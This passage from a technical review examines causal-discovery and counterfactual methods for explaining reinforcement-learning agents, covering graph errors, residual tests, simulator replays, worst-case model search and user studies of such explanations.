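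Without such knowledge, the analyst needs actions that the state does not fully determine. Yu and colleagues added noise to the trained policy when they collected the Lunar Lander data. They don't say why, but noise solves this problem. If the action is $-0.5s$ plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the environment adds its own noise with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the standard error of the action's coefficient after $n$ steps is about

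$$\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_a\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma_s = 0.1$ and 10,000 steps, action noise of 0.01 gives a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish 1 from 0 or −1. Reducing the action noise to 0.001 raises the standard error to 1, which is too large to distinguish them.

Logs from two different policies can also determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If an earlier version of the agent used $a = -0.8s$, its next state was always $0.2s$, so $\alpha - 0.8\beta = 0.2$. Together with $\alpha - 0.5\beta = 0.5$, this gives $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The two equations can be combined because the environment's equations are the same under both policies.

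*A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (2025) treats an agent's actions as interventions and runs the PC algorithm on the agent's trajectories, whatever policy produced them. Its example of a suitable policy sometimes acts at random. Only those random actions are real interventions, because actions chosen in response to the state remain statistically dependent on it.

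PC can also miss causal effects that a skilled agent cancels out. In an example from Peters and colleagues, $X$ affects $Z$ directly with strength $c$ and through $Y$ with strength $ab$. If $ab + c = 0$, the two effects cancel, and $X$ and $Z$ are independent. A competent agent may cause such cancellation on purpose, although researchers usually dismiss it as an unlikely coincidence. Suppose a craft measures a side wind and uses its engines to push back equally hard. Its sideways speed is then unrelated to the wind, so PC removes the edge between them. Yu and colleagues' rule can still find the wind's effect because it compares cases with the same thrust, but only if the thrust doesn't match the wind exactly.

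Adding noise to the actions doesn't guarantee that the log will cover everything that matters. In the StarCraft II task, Yu and colleagues found no arrow from the number of workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything else. They attribute this to too little exploration. The data came from the agent's own training, during which it rarely tried building more workers, so there was little evidence of what workers do. As a result, this graph can't be used to explain that the agent built a worker to earn more money.

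In Lunar Lander, the learned graph has no parents for the outcome "resting", which records whether the craft has come to rest. The paper again attributes this to insufficient data, but it also concludes that resting is not an important consideration for the policy. The missing parents don't support that conclusion, because a landing ends when the craft comes to rest, so even a long log contains few such events. The agent also received a reward for resting, so resting may have shaped its policy during training.

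### When the assumptions fail

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* lists sequential data among the field's open problems because most causal discovery methods assume independent data points, whereas the steps in a trajectory depend on one another. Two features that both drift upwards during an episode will be correlated even if neither affects the other, and thousands of neighbouring steps may provide little more evidence than a few dozen independent ones.

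In *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods on more than 60,000 synthetic datasets, mostly of independent samples. The datasets broke the methods' assumptions in ways such as hidden common causes, measurement errors or cancelling effects. Most methods became much less accurate. PC did worse than random guessing on graphs with 20 variables and many arrows, as did GES, which searches for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. Both did better than chance on smaller graphs with fewer arrows.

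In tests by Montagna and colleagues, methods based on score matching were the most robust. These methods estimate how the log-probability of the data changes as each variable changes, and use this to put the variables in causal order. The order was fairly reliable even with hidden common causes, but the step that chooses individual arrows still added false ones. When a method's settings could not be tuned without knowing the true graph, Montagna and colleagues used the best settings for each dataset. An analyst with real logs can't do this, so results may be worse in practice.

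More recent benchmarks use time series, which are closer to an agent's logs. They don't agree on a single best method:

- Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalCompass*, tested methods in eight scenarios that violate their assumptions. Deep-learning methods had the best overall performance in most of them.
- *Causal-Audit* (2026) describes a benchmark of eight methods under 27 violations. Methods based on independence tests coped with moderate changes in the mechanisms over time but did badly with hidden common causes. Methods that search for the best-scoring graph showed the opposite pattern.
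- *TCD-Arena* (2026) tested ten methods under 33 violations and found that combining several methods can make the results more robust.

An analyst should choose a method based on which assumption is most likely to fail. Independence tests might suit logs in which the agent's behaviour changed during training, while a method that searches for the best-scoring graph might suit logs that lack important variables. Combining methods can reduce their individual errors, but no combination can recover the effect of an action that was always $-0.5s$.

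Some methods allow for hidden variables explicitly. Montagna, Faller and colleagues (2024), in *Score matching through the roof*, assume that each observed variable has the form

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i) + g_i(U^i) + N_i$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ are its observed parents, $U^i$ its hidden ones and $N_i$ independent noise. If the hidden causes add to the effects of the observed ones in this way, and the noise isn't normal wherever an effect is linear, their algorithm can identify some direct causes that independence tests cannot. It can also mark pairs of variables that may share a hidden cause. Those marks would warn the analyst not to rely on the slope between the two variables.

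### How an error in the graph changes a score

The three-feature example from the section on importance scores shows how each kind of error affects the scores. Its equations are $S_2 = 2S_1 + U_2$ and $A = S_1 - 2S_2^2 + 3S_3 + U_a$, and the logged value of $S_2$ is 0.86. The table gives the scores for a very small change in each feature, for an analyst who has the correct action equation but makes one error in the rest of the graph.

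| Graph | Score for $S_1$ | Score for $S_2$ | Score for $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.88 | 3.44 | 3 |
| Arrow $S_1 \to S_2$ missing | 1 | 3.44 | 3 |
| Extra arrow $S_1 \to S_3$, with a fitted slope of 0.1 | 5.58 | 3.44 | 3 |
| Arrow reversed to $S_2 \to S_1$ | 1 | 3.04 | 3 |
| Correct arrows, but $S_1$ and $S_2$ share a hidden cause | 7.60 | 3.44 | 3 |

If the arrow from $S_1$ to $S_2$ is missing, the score for $S_1$ falls to its saliency score of 1, and $S_1$ drops from the most important feature to the least important.

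An extra arrow does less harm, because with enough data and no hidden causes, the regression gives it a slope close to zero. In a smaller sample, the slope might be 0.1, and the action equation then multiplies this error by 3. The harm is greater when the new parent is almost a copy of an existing one, as with the car's two distances.

Reversing the arrow from $S_1$ to $S_2$ changes the scores of both variables, because $S_2$ no longer responds to $S_1$ and $S_1$ now responds to $S_2$. If $S_1$ and $U_2$ have the same variance, the reverse regression has a slope of 0.4, so the effect of $S_2$ on the action changes from −3.44 to −3.04. Peters and colleagues measure a graph's error by counting the pairs of variables for which it gives the wrong effect of an intervention. They prefer this to counting wrong arrows because a reversed arrow produces more wrong effects than an extra one.

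A hidden common cause can distort a score even when every arrow is correct, because it biases the fitted slope, as unrecorded heat did for humidity and crop weight. In the table, the hidden cause is assumed to affect $S_1$ and $S_2$ with a strength of 1 each and to account for half the variance of $S_1$, which raises the fitted slope from 2 to 2.5. Ni shows that independence tests may not reveal the problem. In the chain $X \to Y \to W$, $X$ and $W$ are independent given $Y$ whether or not $X$ and $Y$ share a hidden cause.

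Errors in the transition arrows affect the temporal scores. If the tests miss the arrow from water to the crop, water from yesterday and every earlier day gets a score of exactly zero for today's decision. The true score is small, about 0.014 for the irrigation day, but a user who saw a zero might conclude that the agent's past watering doesn't influence what it does now.

When the tests leave several graphs possible, the analyst can compute the scores under each. If the direction of the edge between $S_1$ and $S_2$ is uncertain, the score for $S_1$ is either 5.88 or 1, while the score for $S_3$ is 3 either way. The analyst can then report the score for $S_3$ with some confidence and look for an experiment to settle the score for $S_1$, such as setting $S_1$ at random in a simulator.

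## Testing a fitted model and its explanations

A model's regressions, noise assumption and graph can each be wrong, and no single test checks all three. The table shows the results of three tests for four versions of the irrigated field. In each version, the analyst fits an additive model to the logs and asks how much the crop would have weighed on the irrigation day if the humidity had been 0.22 instead of 0.12.

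| The field | Held-out prediction | Independence of residuals | Average effect in an experiment | Model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck adds the same amount in any air | passes | passes | passes | 0.4407 | 0.4407 |
| Luck varies more in damp air | passes | fails | passes | 0.4407 | 0.4377 |
| Unrecorded heat dries the air and speeds growth | passes | passes | fails | 0.4394 | 0.4407 |
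| Warmth helps in dry air and harms in damp air | passes | passes | passes | 0.4407 | 0.4479 |

The third row assumes linear effects and normal distributions. To expose the error in the last row, the analyst has to rerun the same day with the same random draws but a different humidity, which is possible only in a simulator.

### Predicting new data

Held-out prediction compares each equation's output with trajectories not used in fitting. It can reveal overfitting and a badly chosen functional form, but it is insensitive to causes with small effects. On the irrigation day, humidity changes the crop's weight by about 0.007 per unit. If the effect were the same every day, normal variation in humidity would move the weight by about 0.0015, while the random bonus has a standard deviation of 0.0087. Leaving humidity out of the crop equation would therefore increase the typical prediction error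 by only about 1.5%, but it would remove humidity's entire indirect effect on watering.

A high correlation between predicted and actual states can also be weak evidence that a model is good. In a case study from *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a fitted model's predictions of the next state had a correlation of 0.9997 with the true values in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and 0.994 in Lunar Lander. But these systems change little from one step to the next. If a variable has a correlation of 0.99 with its own previous value, a model that always predicts "no change" also scores 0.99. Scoring the predicted change is more informative.

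Holding out a whole policy is a harder test than holding out trajectories. The equations $s' = s + a$, $s' = 0.5s$ and $s' = -a$ fitted the logs of the agent with $a = -0.5s$ equally well. For its earlier version, which used $a = -0.8s$, they predict $0.2s$, $0.5s$ and $0.8s$ respectively, and only the first prediction is correct.

### Testing whether the residuals depend on the parents

Testing the additive-noise assumption requires a measure that can detect any dependence between the residuals and the parents, not only correlation. Analysts often use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether cases with similar parent values also tend to have similar residuals.

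For $n$ cases, the analyst computes a similarity $K_{ij}$ between the parents of cases $i$ and $j$, and a similarity $L_{ij}$ between their residuals. A common choice is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two cases and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. From each entry, the analyst subtracts its row's average and its column's average, then adds the overall average. With tildes for the adjusted values, the statistic is

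$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

With unlimited data and a similarity measure of this kind, HSIC is zero only if the parents and residuals are independent.

Suppose the residual is 1 or −1 in dry air and 2 or −2 in damp air, and all four cases are equally common. The average residual is zero in both conditions, so the residual's correlation with dampness is zero. The parent similarity is 1 for two days with the same kind of air and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma = 1$ for the residuals. Two random days have an average residual similarity of 0.534 if the air was the same and 0.309 if it was different. HSIC is 0.056, a quarter of the difference between these averages. If the residuals were 1 or −1 in both kinds of air, both averages would be 0.568 and HSIC would be zero.

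In a finite sample, HSIC is slightly above zero even for independent variables. To judge whether a value could be chance, the analyst shuffles the residuals many times, recomputes HSIC each time and checks how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. Neighbouring steps in an agent's logs are related, so it is better to swap the residuals of whole trajectories. The residuals should come from held-out data, and the test should cover all the parents together, since the residuals may depend on a combination of parents but on no single one.

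With a very large log, the test will reject almost any model, because every regression has some small error. So the analyst should also check how much the spread of the residuals changes between, say, dry and damp days. Wang and colleagues report no test of this kind for their additive equations.

A model can pass a residual independence test even if a hidden cause has biased its slopes. With linear effects and normal distributions, the crop residuals are independent of humidity even when unrecorded heat has given the fitted slope the wrong sign. Testing the residuals against rainfall would reveal the problem. Damp air usually comes with cool weather, which slows growth, so the regression predicts poor growth whenever the air is damp. Rain makes the air damp without cooler weather here, so crops do better than predicted on rainy days, by about 0.009 per unit of rainfall. This check works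 only if rain is unrelated to heat and affects the crop only through humidity.

Passing every test on the residuals would still not establish the counterfactual, as the mirror mechanism showed.

### Experiments and replays

To test the model's average effects, the analyst can set the humidity at random, with a humidifier or in a simulator, and compare the average growth at each level with the model's prediction. This would reveal the bias from unrecorded heat, because the random setting doesn't depend on the weather, but it would miss errors that average out, such as ignoring that warmth helps some crops and harms others.

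A replay tests the counterfactual itself. It has four steps:

1. Save the simulator's complete state at the logged decision, including the state of its random number generator.
2. Restore this state and run the simulator unchanged, to confirm that it reproduces the log.
3. Restore the state again, change one feature and let everything downstream respond to the same random draws.
4. Compare each variable with the fitted model's counterfactual.

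In the irrigated field, a replay can continue to the day after irrigation. Suppose that day's draws give rainfall of 0.50, radiation of 0.80 and a crop bonus of 0.018. The first two rows of the table come from the simulator's equations, without and with the extra 0.1 of humidity on the irrigation day. The last row comes from a model that carries over 0.2 of each day's humidity instead of 0.3 but is otherwise correct.

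| Next day | Humidity | Crop weight | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 0.386 | 0.5275 | 0.845 |
| Replay | 0.416 | 0.5278 | 0.824 |
| Fitted model | 0.406 | 0.5278 | 0.831 |

The model's estimate of the effect on watering is only two thirds of the true effect, and the humidity column shows which equation is wrong. Over many logged decisions, the analyst could report the average error in the counterfactual action, how often its direction is wrong, and how often the model ranks the wrong feature as most important. Wang and colleagues had what they needed to measure these errors in the irrigation experiment, because they wrote both the simulator and the policy.

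For a replay, the analyst must be able to restore and alter the simulator and run the policy. Testing an intra-state edge also requires access to the code between two updates. To test the arrow from humidity to crop weight, the analyst must change humidity after the program computes it and before the program uses it to grow the crop. Many simulators update all features in a single call, so the analyst can change a feature only between steps.

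A replay settles whether an explanation is correct for an agent that works only in the simulator, provided that the same random numbers represent the same chance events. If the explanation is about a real field, the replay shows only what would happen if chance affected the field in the same way as it affects the simulator.

Simulations can also supply the explanation itself. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXIS, which combines counterfactual simulations with a language model's ability to summarise.

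### Searching for the model that disagrees most

Without a simulator, an analyst can estimate how wrong a counterfactual might be with Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's worst-case search. They train one model in the usual way, then train a second to fit the data equally well while its counterfactuals differ as much as possible from the first's. If the second model were the true one, the difference between their counterfactuals would be the first model's error.

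Let $L(\theta)$ measure how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits the data, and let $D(\theta, \theta_1)$ be the average disagreement between its counterfactuals and those of the first model, $\theta_1$. The second model solves

$$\max_\theta\; D(\theta, \theta_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) = L(\theta_1)$$

To measure disagreement, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman take a logged case, choose new parent values at random from the data and compare the two models' answers. They first tried to maximise disagreement with a penalty for poor fit, but training was unstable because disagreement can grow without limit. Instead, they set a target level of disagreement $d$ and minimise

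$$L(\theta) + \left(D(\theta, \theta_1) - d\right)^2$$

They repeat this for a range of targets and look for the level at which the fit starts to get worse.

The method was tested on two simulated systems. The first has a thickness $T$ and an intensity $Y = 191\,\sigma(0.5\,U + 2T - 5) + 64$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve and $U$ is normal noise. The intensity always rises with the noise, so the data determine the counterfactuals. As expected, encouraging any disagreement made the fit worse.

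The second system has two-dimensional noise and a two-dimensional outcome, linked by a neural network with random initial weights. The second model's counterfactuals could differ from the first's by a normalised squared error of up to about 1 before its fit worsened. That is roughly the error of always assuming that the change has no effect, so in the worst case the fitted model's counterfactuals are no more accurate than that assumption.

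We can calculate the normalised worst-case error for the shift and mirror mechanisms by hand. Under the shift mechanism, changing $T$ always moves the outcome by 1, so assuming no effect gives a squared error of 1. Of the invertible alternatives, the mirror mechanism differs most from the shift mechanism, with an average squared difference of 1/3. The normalised worst-case error is therefore 1/3.

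The search covers only the class of models the analyst allows. A search among additive models would find no disagreement even if the noise isn't additive, so testing that assumption requires searching a wider class, such as all invertible mechanisms. The search can also miss the worst model and so underestimate the error. Because the estimate is an average over many cases, the error for a particular decision may be larger.

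For an agent, the analyst could run the search on the environment's equations and pass the altered states from both models to the actual policy. If the policy chooses the same action for both, this disagreement between the models doesn't affect the explanation.

### Predicting the agent's actions

Many researchers evaluate explanations by testing how well the underlying model predicts what the agent will do. Madumal and colleagues did this for their action influence models, in which each equation describes how one action changes one variable. At each step, they predict every variable's next value and find the one that would differ most from its present value. The action attached to that equation is their prediction. They tried three kinds of regression on six agents:

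| Environment | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| CartPole | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| Lunar Lander | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

The result for BipedalWalker is low partly because its actions are continuous, which the method doesn't handle well. The other figures are hard to judge because Madumal and colleagues do not report how often each agent took its most common action. For example, if an agent trains new units 90% of the time, always guessing that action would be right 90% of the time, without a causal model.

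The prediction rule also assumes that the agent picks the action with the biggest effect. This assumption is about the agent's policy, but the equations describe the environment. The rule's predictions also depend on units, because a variable with values in the hundreds tends to change more than one with values in the tens, and the published rule does not rescale the variables.

*CausalXRL* (2026) predicts the action from its direct causes in the graph, making one prediction per cause and weighting each by the strength of that cause's arrow. In MicroRTS-Lite, a small strategy game, its predictions were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree and 75.3% for a linear model. In PongDuel, a two-player version of Pong, the figures were 90.2%, 88.3% and 81.5%. The decision tree was more accurate only in CartPole.

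These comparisons don't show that the causal graph improved the predictions. *CausalXRL* uses sums of many regression trees, which are more flexible than a single tree. A fairer baseline would use the same kind of regression with all the features and no graph. The test set also excludes cases in which the model found no cause for the action, and the paper doesn't report how many.

Even perfect predictions would not show that a causal claim is true. On a 100-metre road, the rule "brake 80 metres from the start" predicts every action of the car that brakes 20 metres from the goal. On a 120-metre road, the same rule predicts that the car will brake 20 metres earlier than it does.

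A low score also doesn't show that a causal model is wrong. If an agent takes its preferred action 80% of the time and otherwise picks another at random, a model with exactly the right probabilities predicts only 80% of the agent's actions. A more relevant test is to change one input, query the policy and check whether the model predicts the new action or its new probability.

### Whether the explanations help people

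Madumal and colleagues also tested their explanations on 120 people recruited online and split into four equal groups. The participants watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action, and received one of three kinds of explanation. The fourth group received none. Everyone then watched eight new clips and chose the agent's next action from three descriptions, or answered "I don't know". A correct answer earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong answer none.

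| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal, with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from either.

The mean of 8.53 is close to the 8 points someone would get by always answering "I don't know". Madumal and colleagues therefore also counted "I don't know" as wrong, and the means hardly changed because almost nobody had chosen it. With that scoring, the means correspond to about 5.5 correct answers out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 without any, compared with 2.7 from guessing. The explanations helped people predict roughly one more action in eight.

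Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of variables, but not significantly better for understanding. Trust did not increase significantly on any of the four questions about it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust may take more interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, nevertheless reports that what appears to be this study also found higher trust. The mistake may come from the study's abstract, which lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better.

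In the *CausalXRL* study, eight experienced players gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal models and four out of eight with SHAP values. Each player answered different questions under the two conditions and could also look back at earlier states when using SHAP values.

If each person answered one question per condition, as these totals suggest, four people did better with the causal model and nobody did worse. If the two displays were equally useful, a four-to-none split in favour of the causal model would happen by chance one time in 16. *CausalXRL* describes the evidence as exploratory.

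The questions may also have favoured the causal models. One was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The causal model's display had arrows from the enemy's heavy units to the units they affect, so a participant could read a likely answer from it. Average trust ratings for the local causal models ranged from 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5, but the paper gives no ratings for SHAP, so these ratings don't show a gain in trust over SHAP.

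Both studies measured whether people could predict a game, and an explanation can help with that even if its arrows are wrong. To test whether the causal content matters, researchers could show another group an equally plausible graph with false arrows. They could also ask participants what the agent would do after a specific change to the state, and check the answers by running the policy on the changed state.

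### Stability as a measure of quality

The case study in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 survey, evaluates explanations by their stability. Its scores measure how strongly the predicted next state responds to each feature. In CartPole, their variance across similar states was 0.003, compared with 0.076 for random attribution, a reduction of 96%. In Lunar Lander, it was 0.023, compared with 0.074 for random attribution, a reduction of 68%. The survey's headline figure of 82% is the average of the two reductions.

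A number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.083, so the baseline's variances are about what random scores would give. A method that gave every feature the same score in every state would reduce the variance by 100%, to zero, without explaining anything. Unstable scores can also be correct, because the effects of a spacecraft's engines change when its legs touch the ground, and a good explanation should change with them.

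The scores also explain the environment, not the agent's choice. The pole's angle scored highest in CartPole because it affects how the pole moves next, and it would affect that motion in the same way even if the agent ignored the angle.

The survey itself advises checking causal models against held-out interventions, but this experiment reports only how well predicted next states match actual ones. A stronger evaluation would compare the scores with how the policy responds to altered inputs, and compare their stability with that of saliency or SHAP scores for the same agent.

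### A study of a mobile network

In *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) apply structural causal models to an agent that controls a simulated wireless network. They learn equations for the network's dynamics and the reward, then use them to explain the long-term effects of actions, such as why one action leads to a higher reward than another.

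Their university's publication record dates the paper to October 2026. The conference it names was scheduled for 16–19 July in Crete, according to the call for papers by Papaleonidas (2025), in *Springer CFP, AIAI 2026 / EANN*. The October date may be when the proceedings were published.

According to the abstract, the learned model closely approximates the network's transitions, the explanations are meaningful and the policy loses little performance. The abstract mentions comparisons with other explanation methods but gives no figures. A close match to the transitions would support the regressions but not the counterfactuals. Because the network is a simulation, Islam and colleagues could in principle check the counterfactuals by replaying it with the same random draws.
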